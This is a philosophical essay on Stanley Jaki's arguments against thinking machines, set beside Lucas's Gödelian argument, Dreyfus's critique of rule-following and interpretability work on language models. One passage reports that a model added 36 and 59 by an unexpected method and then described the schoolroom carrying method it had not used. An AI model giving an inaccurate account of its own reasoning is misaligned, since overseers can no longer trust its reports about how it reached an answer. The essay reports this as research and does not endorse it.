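# Stanley L. Jaki and the Early Critics of Artificial Intelligence: A Comparison with Dreyfus, Lucas and Weizenbaum

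## What did Jaki argue against thinking machines, and who were the other critics?

Stanley L. Jaki (1924–2009) was a Hungarian-born Benedictine priest with doctorates in theology and physics, who wrote mainly on the history of science. In *Brain, Mind and Computers* (1969), he argued that thinking machines are impossible. He was one of a small group of writers who attacked artificial intelligence (AI) in its first two decades, when programs could prove theorems in elementary logic and play a fair game of checkers. The other three, J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum, are much better known. All four held that something in human thought is beyond computers, but they agreed on very little else.

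### The claims and the critics

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a banquet lecture to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, with whom he built some of the first AI programs, and they published it early the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In its most notorious sentence, Simon said the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that in a "visible future" such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

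Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long stretches of the lecture, including its four predictions for the following ten years. These were that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that critics would accept computer-written music as having real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years later than predicted, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

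Simon based his case on the distinction between algorithms, which are known and reliable procedures for solving well-defined problems, and heuristics, the rules of thumb people use when they have no such procedure. He thought computers had begun to master heuristics, though he admitted that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and another designed small electric motors. The main example was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon had built with J. C. Shaw to search for proofs in mathematical logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems they took from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise, and one of its proofs was more elegant than the one in the treatise. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish an article that listed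 the program as a co-author.

The Logic Theorist is an example of symbolic AI, the approach in which programmers write the symbols and the rules for handling them. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s, and the early critics mostly had it in mind. Most of today's prominent systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical connections that training adjusts, not from hand-written rules. Chatbots and AI agents are built on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text.

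Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, published "Minds, Machines and Gödel" in 1961. In it, he used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue against mechanism, the doctrine that the mind is a kind of machine.

Dreyfus was a philosopher whose brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND hired him through Stuart to assess Newell and Simon's programme. He later developed his assessment, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus granted that the research had shown computers solving certain specific kinds of problem, but thought it gave no insight into intelligence itself.

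Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily its users confided in it. His *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is mainly about which tasks people should not hand to computers, even if computers can do them.

Jaki argued against physicalism, the view that physical processes explain everything about the mind. He defended dualism, the view that the mind or soul is not physical, but he thought mind and body were more closely joined than in Descartes's dualism, where the soul is merely attached to the body. In *Language, Logic, Logos*, Jaki (1988) described the mind as "in the most intimate symbiosis with the body", dependent on it for all its activity but not reducible to it.

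That essay also shows that Jaki was offended mainly by the 1957 lecture's claim that machines think. He complained that most readers had been more startled by the forecast of how much machines would soon think about, when the claim itself should have startled them more. For Jaki, understanding is the act of grasping what a word or symbol means, and it is remarkable that it happens at all, however small its range.

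### A book that began as a chapter

Jaki explained how he came to write *Brain, Mind and Computers* in an article of the same title (Jaki, 1972). In 1952, as a young professor of theology, he had the idea of using modern physics to build a conclusive proof of God's existence. He then lost his voice in a surgical mishap and could not teach, so he took a doctorate in physics. By the end of it he was convinced that the method of physics could neither prove nor disprove God's existence, and he turned to documenting the limits of physics in physicists' own words.

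Half of Jaki's *The Relevance of Physics* (1966) deals with failed hopes of turning other subjects into branches of physics. He had planned a chapter on psychology for this half, but it grew into a separate book. Herder and Herder published it in 1969 at 267 pages, and Gateway Editions reprinted it in 1978 with a new introduction. The third edition (1989) runs to 316 pages, which is consistent with reports that Jaki added a fifth chapter.

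The aim was modest, at least on paper. Jaki wrote in 1972 that he had not tried to produce "a resounding proof of brain-mind dualism". He wanted to clear the air, and each of the original four chapters takes up something that he thought physicalists needed and did not have:

- a physical model of the mind, which the electronic computer was supposed to supply;
- evidence that the brain really resembles some known mechanism, preferably a computer;
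- a way of sorting all psychological processes into quantities;
- a reduction of reasoning to combinations of atomic concepts, each a faithful copy of something perceived.

In the opening chapter, on computers and physics, Jaki argued from history. He traced the computer from Blaise Pascal's adding machine through Leibniz, Charles Babbage and Lord Kelvin to Vannevar Bush, Howard Aiken and John von Neumann. Jaki maintained that all of them "took pains to emphasize" that such machines did not think. His favourite case was Babbage, the nineteenth-century English designer of calculating engines, who used the theory of such engines to defend the possibility of miracles in his book *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*. Philip and Emily Morrison's edition of Babbage's writings includes only a short footnote on the book and an excerpt from an appendix, an omission that Jaki considered close to conspiracy.

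Jaki had a point that histories of computing neglect the faith of its pioneers. Montgomery (2004), in *Computer Origins and the Defense of the Faith*, likewise finds that Pascal and Babbage were orthodox believers with a strong interest in defending Christianity, and that accounts of early computing rarely mention it. But their faith doesn't seem to be evidence either way on whether machines can think, because people who build a device have no special authority on that question.

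Jaki's list is also selective. The 1972 version omits Alan Turing, who did as much for the theory of the computer as anyone on it and argued in 1950 that machines might well come to think. The later essay mentions his discussions about building a large computer at Manchester and names him among the promoters of machine intelligence. So not all the great contributors were on Jaki's side.

In the chapters on the brain and on psychology, Jaki argued from the failure to explain the mind in physical terms. Nobody had found how the brain stores or retrieves a memory, or given a physiological account of consciousness. Charles Sherrington, whom Jaki ranked as the century's foremost student of the brain, thought such an account would take four hundred more years of research. In psychology, Freud drew up a plan in 1895 to reduce the subject to physics and dropped it within a year. Freudians, behaviourists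 and Gestalt psychologists had disagreed ever since about how much to borrow from physics. In the chapter on thought and language, Jaki added Wittgenstein's unsuccessful search for atomic concepts and the disappointing results of machine translation.

All this may have been fair comment in 1969, but it is a weak defence of dualism because later programs might succeed where earlier ones failed. Jaki later described this weakness better than most of his critics did. "Holes in scientific knowledge have an uncanny way of being filled up", he warned in 1988, and he advised opponents of AI not to rest the existence of the mind on the failures of programmers. He expected formalization, the statement of knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, to advance "by leaps and bounds". If we follow that advice, much of the material in the book's middle chapters no longer supports his case, and the remaining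 argument does not depend on whether any program succeeds or fails.

### The gutter and the universal

The 1972 article closes with a rebuke to people on Jaki's own side. Some of them argued from Gödel's theorem that the mind can do at least one thing that a machine cannot. Jaki thought this gave the game away, because it conceded that machines do the other things, such as adding and multiplying. His reply was that they do not even add. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

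1. A computer collects electrical impulses and channels them along routes that its makers fixed in advance.
2. A gutter does the same with raindrops, and a gutter does not add.
3. To add is to grasp what the numbers and the steps mean.
4. Only a mind can do that, and it does so by drawing the meaning out of what the machine has been through.

Therefore "machines do not add, they do not calculate". A person adds, with the machine's help.

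The argument leans heavily on step 3, which says what adding is. The 1988 essay tries to explain why no machine could meet that standard, and here Jaki draws on the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas:

1. Every word is a universal. "Stone" applies to any stone whatever. Even "this", which we use to pin our speech to one object, can be said of any object.
2. To know a word is to perceive something universal in a particular case.
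3. A machine consists of singular items, and everything that happens in it is a singular event.
4. Nothing wholly singular and material can perceive a universal.

So, for Jaki, a machine cannot know even one word. He called this the "fundamental and only ground" for denying knowledge to machines. In his view, a critic who grants the computer ordinary understanding but not creativity, or knowledge but not purpose, has already lost the argument. He quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and one of incalculable power within months after that. The forecast failed badly, but Jaki accepted its logic that once a machine understands anything, nothing in principle stops it from understanding everything.

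Both arguments, however, seem to apply to brains as well. A neuron takes in impulses and passes others on. It is as singular as a transistor, and one nerve cell contains no more arithmetic than one raindrop. If singular parts with singular workings cannot know a word, then a brain cannot know one either. Jaki would have agreed, because he believed that the immaterial mind does the knowing, working through the brain. But the arguments must assume this dualism to count against computers alone, so they give readers who do not already believe in an immaterial mind no reason to treat people and machines differently.

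On a more generous reading, Jaki argues that we are not merely matter because we plainly grasp universals and matter cannot. Dualism is then the conclusion, and the argument depends on the claim that nothing singular and material can perceive a universal. Jaki treats that claim as more or less evident, but it isn't. The slot of a vending machine is one particular piece of metal, yet it responds to any coin of the right size, including coins not yet minted. The slot has no idea what a coin is, which shows that responding to a kind of thing falls short of understanding it, but not that understanding requires something immaterial.

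A separate problem with the gutter comparison is that gutters don't work like adding circuits. In an adding circuit, a high voltage can stand for 1 and a low voltage for 0, so that voltages represent numbers in binary. For each column, the circuit takes the two digits and any carry from the column to the right. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and carries 1 to the left if at least two are. Given 011 and 101 (three and five), it produces 1000 (eight), and given any other pair of numbers within its capacity, it would have produced their sum instead. No state of an ordinary gutter stands for three or five, although rainwater does pool in it and one could use it with a measuring jug to add volumes.

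A defender of Jaki can answer that the circuit's states stand for numbers only because we read them that way. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised this kind of problem with an invented function, "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If a device has only ever handled small numbers, its record fits both functions. Looking inside the device doesn't settle which one it computes, because any real device wears out and has a limited capacity, so someone must still decide which of its behaviour counts as correct. James Ross, in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992), concluded that human thought cannot be wholly physical, because it is sometimes definitely addition and no physical process ever is.

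This is probably the best version of Jaki's case, though Jaki did not make it himself. Kripke, however, raised the puzzle about people, and his sceptic holds that nothing about a person settles the matter either. Ross therefore has to insist that something about us does.

### Bube and Hofstadter

The editors printed a comment by Richard Bube, a materials scientist at Stanford and a fellow Christian, after Jaki's 1972 article. Bube listed four views of body and soul. In strict dualism, the two are independent and the soul is the true person. The second view compares soul and body to a pianist and a piano, and the person to the music, which needs both. In the third, the soul is real but emerges from the organisation of a living body, much as life emerges from the organisation of lifeless parts. The fourth is materialism, which holds that there is no soul. Bube preferred the third view and complained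 that Jaki wrote as if only the first and last existed.

Jaki replied six months later in *No Other Options* (1972), arguing that the middle positions reduce to the outer ones. In his view, the analogy of the pianist and the piano is just Descartes's distorted version of strict dualism. He added that if the "I" is a product of bodily development, it must vanish when the body dissolves, so this position is materialism "couched in sophisticated terms". Bube had suggested that God keeps the dead person's identity in mind until the resurrection. Jaki answered that God would then be keeping only a possibility, not a person.

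Jaki's reply has some force as an argument between two believers about life after death, but almost none as an answer about thinking. Whether a mind can outlast its body is a separate question from whether organised matter can have a mind in the meantime. Bube's third option matters for computers because it denies that a whole can do only what its parts can do. Jaki relies on that assumption when he argues from singular components to a machine that knows nothing, and his reply doesn't defend it. Emergence doesn't show that computers understand, but it means that whether they do depends on how they are organised, which has to be investigated.

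Douglas Hofstadter gave the book less attention. In the bibliography of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his defence of the idea that minds can arise from mechanical rules, he described it as a work "whose every page exudes contempt for the computational paradigm for understanding the mind", but allowed that it had points "interesting to ponder". Jaki quoted both remarks with some bitterness. He objected that Hofstadter had pondered none of the points and had not even mentioned the four main ones, although they were listed in the preface to the edition Hofstadter cited.

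The grievance is fair, though a bibliography is not the usual place for a rebuttal, and much of Hofstadter's book is in effect an answer to Jaki. Hofstadter compares the brain to an ant colony, which as a whole behaves intelligently in ways that no single ant does, and he locates meaning in the match between patterns in a system and patterns in the world. Jaki responded that Hofstadter discussed intelligent behaviour but never what it is to be intelligent. He also thought Hofstadter contradicted himself by urging readers to wrestle with the puzzle and come away with new insights, which Jaki believed no machine could do. But Hofstadter rejected that assumption, and if people are sufficiently rich mechanisms, then some mechanisms do wrestle with puzzles.

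### How a language model adds

In 1969 people knew how a computer did sums, because engineers had designed the circuit. Language models run on ordinary chips, but no programmer writes the method by which a model answers a sum in words or digits, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. This research is called interpretability. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke the network's activity down into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, and traced which features influenced which.

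In their example, the model added 36 and 59 using two processes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total. The other handled only the last digits, using features that responded to a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9 and made an answer ending in 5 more likely. Combining the two results gave 95. The same last-digit features were also active in text that contained no explicit sum, such as when the model had to predict the year a particular journal volume was published. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolroom method of adding the ones and carrying, which it had not used.

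These findings somewhat weaken Jaki's comparison of a machine to a gutter. His machine sends impulses along routes laid down by its makers, but this model's routes came from training, and they form a method that few people would have thought of writing. Part of that method was general, so the model wasn't simply looking up a stored answer to "36 + 59". The same part worked for any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9, including in settings that look nothing like arithmetic homework.

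We shouldn't conclude that the model understands addition. A feature that responds to every number ending in 6 is far more elaborate than a coin slot, but we can still ask whether it involves any understanding. The model also describes its own method incorrectly, evidently because it learned how to add separately from how people describe adding. This doesn't rule out understanding, since people are also bad at describing how their brains arrive at an answer, and nobody infers from this that they can't add.

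Anyone who thinks understanding consists of having the right general and flexible processes can treat the Anthropic result as evidence, and ask how far the model's method extends and where it breaks down. Jaki could not, because he held that understanding is a primary datum that cannot be explained in terms of anything else. He would have regarded any mechanism researchers found inside a machine as more channelling. By the same reasoning, a complete wiring diagram of a person working out 36 + 59 would not show understanding either. Jaki would have accepted this, since he never believed that the brain by itself did the adding.

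## Does Gödel's theorem show that the mind is not a machine?

Lucas argued that for any machine, there is a sentence of arithmetic that the machine cannot establish but that a person can see to be true. Naming a specific task let him avoid the question of what understanding is. He based his argument on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Jaki drew on the same theorems, but he thought that people who argued as Lucas did conceded far too much.

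### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. "Mechanical" means that a fixed procedure can decide whether any given list of formulas is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence it can express.

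The first incompleteness theorem covers any formal system that includes the basic laws for adding and multiplying whole numbers. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove a certain sentence G in its language. Gödel also showed that the system cannot prove the negation of G, but for this he needed a stronger condition, omega-consistency. An omega-consistent system never proves that some number has a property while also proving that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove if it is merely consistent.

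The second theorem, in its usual form, applies to systems that include Peano's axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove the standard sentence that expresses its consistency.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf gave a compact account of the proofs in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 1967). G, the Gödel sentence, comes about like this:

1. Give every formula, and every list of formulas, its own number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. There is an arithmetical formula B(x, y) that is true exactly when x is the number of a proof of formula number y, and the system can work out whether it holds for any two particular numbers.
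2. Some formulas have a blank for a number, such as "*n* is even". Let A(*n*) be the formula "putting *n* into the blank of formula number *n* gives a sentence with no proof". This too is arithmetic, because filling a blank is another calculation on numbers.
3. A(*n*) has a number of its own, *a*. Put *a* into its blank, and call the result G.
4. G therefore means that putting *a* into the blank of formula number *a* gives a sentence with no proof. But that sentence is G itself. The system can do this calculation, so it proves "G if and only if G is not provable here".

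Now suppose the system proves G. The proof has a number, and the system can confirm that this is the number of a proof of G, so it also proves "G is provable here". By step 4 it then proves the negation of G, which makes it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and because G amounts to the claim that it has no proof in the system, G is true.

The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside the system, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, and we have just seen that no consistent system does. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

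### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the first theorem to the falsity of mechanism:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, so everything the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
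3. A person standing outside the system can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is something that it cannot do and a mind can.

Therefore no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas knew that his opponents would try to repair the machine. They could add G as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a Gödel sentence of its own. They could also program it to go on adding Gödel sentences forever. Lucas correctly replied that this infinite list follows a finite rule, so the machine still corresponds to a formal system and still has a Gödel sentence.

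Lucas claimed less than people sometimes suppose. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects, and he admitted that the question on which they fail is a "niggling" one. Alan Turing had pointed out in 1950 that beating one machine in this way is a petty triumph, since no one can beat all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and that one difference settles that question.

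Lucas did not rule out artificial minds. If a system became so complex that its parts no longer explained what it did, he wrote, it might have "a mind of its own", and its builders would have created a mind much as parents do. He would then have stopped calling it a machine. Jaki could never have accepted that people might build a mind. Lucas's exception does not cover today's AI, because a digital computer follows definite rules however complex its program is, apart from random choices that the rules allow.

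### Do we know that the machine is consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if the system is consistent, then G", and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, Lucas must know that its system is consistent. A system that represented a whole human mind would be extremely complicated, and nobody knows how to show that it is consistent. Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorems would not apply to them.

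Lucas had two replies. In 1961 he argued that it is reasonable for us to assert our own consistency. We do contradict ourselves, but we treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove any statement. He added that the second theorem rules out a proof of consistency from inside the system, but not an informal argument from outside it.

He gave the other reply in *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003), which first appeared in 1968. He argued that his opponent must supply the missing premise. Anyone who claims that a system T is equivalent to Lucas must hold that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system would not be a plausible model of a rational person. Once the opponent concedes this, Lucas can assert T's Gödel sentence, which T cannot prove.

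The earlier reply shows only that we try to be consistent, not that we succeed. Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory, which he thought deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction. Mathematicians replaced it, but before the contradiction was found, those who relied on the theory would have vouched for its consistency. By 1968 Lucas was calling our belief in our own consistency "an act of faith".

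The later reply treats a supposition as knowledge. If neuroscientists copied a woman's brain into a program, cell by cell, and found that the program answered questions just as she did, they would have good evidence that the two were equivalent without knowing whether the program was consistent. She could reason that if she is this program, and it is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. But the program could also prove that its consistency implies the sentence, and neither would have established the sentence itself.

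### Might we be machines without knowing which?

Benacerraf rebuilt Lucas's argument line by line to find out what it needs. To reach a contradiction, Lucas has to make three assumptions about some machine M:

- M can prove everything that I can prove;
- I can prove that M is adequate for arithmetic;
- I can prove that everything M proves is within my own reach.

Only the first is essential to mechanism. Gödel's theorems show that the three cannot all be true, but not which one to give up. I could still be a machine whose program is too complex for me to identify. Benacerraf wrote that, in that case, my nature bars me from obeying the old command to "know thyself".

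Lucas thought that this left mechanism without content. He argued that someone who is told he is a machine, but not which one, has learned nothing that need worry him. He also accused Benacerraf of omega-inconsistency for holding that a person is some machine even though, for each particular machine, there is an argument that the person is not that one.

But it is meaningful to say that a sealed calculator runs on a program nobody has read. The second charge would be serious if Lucas had an argument against each machine, but he has one only against machines he knows to be consistent.

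Benacerraf also doubted that the machine is missing anything. A machine called Maud cannot prove its Gödel sentence by its own rules, but Lucas can't prove the sentence by those rules either. He has an informal argument, and nothing in Gödel's theorems prevents Maud from producing the same argument, so long as it does not count the result as one of its proofs. Lucas replied that a single program governs all of Maud's output, formal and informal, so all of it belongs to one larger formal system with a Gödel sentence of its own. That is true if the larger system is consistent. But to see that the new sentence is true, Lucas must first know that all of Maud's informal judgements are consistent, so he faces Putnam's objection again.

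In an appendix, Benacerraf raised a problem that involves no machine. Consider the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence", and assume, as Lucas's argument seems to require, that I can prove only truths. If I could prove the sentence, it would be false, so I cannot prove it. But then it is true, and I have just proved it. I find this more damaging to Lucas's argument than the dispute about Maud, because it suggests that the unlimited power to see truths that he attributes to minds may be incoherent.

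### What Gödel and Jaki made of the theorems

Gödel doubted that the mind is a machine, but he did not claim that his theorems prove it isn't one. In a lecture in December 1951, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that it can never solve. He left open that there might be a theorem-proving machine "which in fact is equivalent to mathematical intuition", and that people might even discover it by experiment, though they could not prove that it was equivalent. Benacerraf reached a position close to this sixteen years later.

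Jaki quoted this passage in his 1988 essay and disliked it. He thought Gödel had granted computers the ability to know, denying them only mathematical certainty, and had forgotten that our certainty about ordinary things comes first. Jaki seems to have misread Gödel, who was discussing which theorems a machine might produce and described a limit on what we could prove about the machine.

Jaki's own argument starts from Gödel's second theorem. In 1972 he wrote that arithmetic is reliable only if its laws are consistent, and that a proof of their consistency must rest on outside assumptions that themselves need proof. Such steps are metamathematical, meaning they are about mathematics rather than within it. He claimed that by definition they have no "quantitative symbolization" that engineers could build into a computer. In 1988 he argued more briefly that a machine needs a proof of its own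 consistency to work as a machine should, and that it cannot go outside itself to get one.

The 1988 essay also repeats his warning against the popular argument from Gödel. Neither text names Lucas, though the warning fits his argument well.

The 1969 book may have taken a different position. The 1988 essay cites pages 214–216 of the book for a summary of the debates about Gödel. According to a reader's blog post, *Jaki's Comments on Human Consciousness and Computers* (2012), the book maintains that a human mind can always "out-Godel" a machine. Both the argument and the phrase are Lucas's. If the post is right, Jaki had turned against the argument within three years. But the reader may have mistaken Jaki's summary of the debate for his own opinion, and it would be odd for Jaki to reverse himself without comment in an article about the book.

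Jaki's claim about metamathematics is wrong, and Gödel's proof is the counterexample. "This list of formulas is a proof of that one" is a metamathematical statement, which the formula B(x, y) expresses in arithmetic. Computers can also check proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Natarajan Shankar used a program to do this for the first theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson used another for both theorems in 2013.

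A machine also does not need a proof of its consistency to run. A pocket calculator contains no such proof and still gives 4 for 2 + 2. A program that derives theorems from contradictory axioms also runs, and will eventually print both a statement and its negation. When mathematicians want a consistency proof, they use a stronger system, and a computer can work in that system too. The regress that Jaki described is real, but it applies to people as much as to machines.

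Jaki could answer that the software only manipulates symbols and that Shankar and Paulson supplied the meaning. But that is his earlier argument about understanding, which does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The communities, which maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools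 had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", the company's language model, as Yates reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). He guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

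Other results that autumn needed less guidance. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. In September the company had already published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

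None of this refutes Lucas. Lean's logic is a formal system, so if it is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that no Lean proof can establish. The Riemann hypothesis was evidently provable in Lean, and Lucas never said otherwise. He needed only one sentence that each machine cannot prove, and proving another theorem, however hard, does not make that sentence provable.

The results do make that sentence matter much less. In 1961, when programs could prove only elementary theorems, one could still hope that Gödel's theorem meant people would always be needed for some mathematics. But the only truths that Lucas's argument puts beyond a machine and within our reach are sentences built from the machine's own rules, which hardly anyone would otherwise want to prove. Mathematicians do care about some statements that their usual axioms cannot settle, such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns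 the sizes of infinite sets, but Gödel's reasoning doesn't let people see whether those are true.

Even with Lean's Gödel sentence, it is hard to find any advantage humans have. A mathematician accepts the sentence because she trusts that Lean is consistent. Claude can give the same argument in English, outside Lean, on the same assumption, much as Benacerraf imagined Maud doing.

Some dualists now argue from insight instead. Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, argues that a language model may find a valid rule of logic without seeing why it is valid, since training on bad reasoning would have led it to a bad rule just as easily. The Riemann proof is an awkward example for both sides. Lean's checks do not depend on Claude's training, so the proof is not right by luck, but the checks do not explain the proof either. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to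 Torres, and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas. A proof can evidently be correct before anyone understands it as a whole, which gives some support to Jaki's distinction between understanding and formal procedure, but not to his claim that only an immaterial mind can understand.

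## Can everyday human understanding be written as rules?

Dreyfus looked for the limits of machines in things that children can do, such as playing a game, reading a sentence or recognising a face, whereas Lucas looked for them in mathematical logic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus complained that philosophers were discussing love and moral choice in robots before anyone had shown that a computer could manage these simpler tasks. He thought that people do these tasks without following rules, and he expected digital computers to fail at them because they have to follow rules.

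### What the programs lacked

Dreyfus found that most branches of artificial intelligence had a quick early success and then made very little further progress. The exception was pattern recognition, which had no easy early successes. He attributed this to three abilities that people have and the programs of the time lacked.

Dreyfus described what he called fringe consciousness, a vague awareness of things outside the centre of attention. His main example is a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player notices that one of the opponent's rooks is undefended, and only then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called these stages "zeroing in" and "counting out", and thought that chess programs did only the counting out. He asked why a player who could find the rook by a fast unconscious search, as some psychologists might suggest, would then switch to a slow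 and clumsy conscious one.

People can also tell the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned solutions to logic problems by ignoring minor changes to a formula. To make this possible, they first sorted the program's twelve rules into eight "essential" ones, such as turning "P or P" into "P", and four "inessential" ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". Dreyfus pointed out that the step requiring insight was the sorting, which the programmers did themselves before the program ran.

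The remaining ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean pressing up against the speaker when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The phrase is still vague in either setting, but precise enough to get the right result. Dreyfus borrowed another example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a disillusioned pioneer of machine translation. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a program would need to know this too, along with practically everything else that people know, and he thought it hopeless to supply it all.

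Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four kinds, only two of which he thought programmable:

| Kind of activity | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic, where meaning doesn't matter | Memorising nonsense syllables; word-for-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal, with exact rules and manageable calculations | Noughts and crosses; checkers | Good |
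| Complex formal, with exact rules but too many possibilities | Chess; go; harder theorems | Poor without human help |
| Non-formal, where meaning depends on an unstated context | Ordinary language; riddles; distorted patterns | None |

### Rules that need more rules

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions:

- biological: the brain processes information in discrete steps, as if neurons were on/off switches;
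- psychological: the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules;
- epistemological: whatever we understand can be stated formally;
- ontological: the world consists of facts that are independent of one another.

He left the biological assumption to neurophysiologists, whose evidence, he thought, suggested that the brain works more like an analogue device, with continuously varying quantities. His main argument against the others is a regress:

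1. The significance of a fact depends on the situation. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight.
2. A program must therefore identify the situation before it can choose the right rule about knives.
3. It can do so only by applying another rule to other facts.
4. The significance of those facts depends on a wider situation, which the program must identify as well, and so on.

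Dreyfus argues that people escape the regress because they are always already in a situation, which carries over from the moment before. Their needs and purposes make some things in it stand out. A programmer can stop the regress by writing his own sense of what matters into the program, but in everyday life almost anything might matter. Someone betting on a horse can usually go by its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner.

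Dreyfus attributed much of everyday understanding to the body. If you expect water and get a mouthful of milk, for a moment it tastes of neither, because your expectation shapes what you taste. To learn what silk feels like, you have to learn how to move your hand over it. Physicists can describe such movements with equations, but that doesn't mean the person moving solves them.

The regress is a good argument against programs that have to consult a written rule at every step, but it doesn't show that no machine could respond to a situation directly, as people do. Dreyfus came close to saying this. He remarked that a digital computer could simulate a large net of randomly connected neurons and that this would not be the sort of rule-of-thumb program he was attacking, but he didn't pursue the idea.

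### The trouble with "bit"

Jaki made a similar point about words. In 1972 he wrote that concepts have an uncertain margin where they overlap, which machine parts cannot have. He gave better examples in his 1988 essay, where he quoted a dictionary that defines "bench" as "a long seat for several persons" without saying how long or how many. "Bit" is harder still. It can mean the metal bar in a horse's mouth, a short time, an eighth of a dollar, the blade of a hatchet, the tip of a key that pushes the bolt, a small stage role or a unit of information. Jaki added that "bolt" has several meanings too.

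Suppose a programmer tries to write rules for picking the right sense:

1. If the sentence mentions a horse, a bit is a mouthpiece. This fails on "The horse rested for a bit."
2. So "for a bit" means "for a short time". This fails on "She traded her saddle for a bit."
3. So after "traded", a bit is a mouthpiece again. This fails on "She traded jokes for a bit."

To get any further, the programmer has to write down what people exchange for riding equipment and what they exchange for fun. This is knowledge about life rather than about the word "bit", and it has no obvious end.

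A language model contains no such rules. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, and at first the list for "bit" is the same in every sentence. In each of many layers of calculation, a mechanism called attention then scores how relevant the earlier words are to the current one and mixes in information from those that score highly. The numbers for "bit" therefore end up different after "traded her saddle" than after "traded jokes". The model learns this scoring during training, when it predicts the next word in enormous quantities of text and a procedure slightly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Confusing a horse's bit with a short time leads to bad predictions, so training discourages it.

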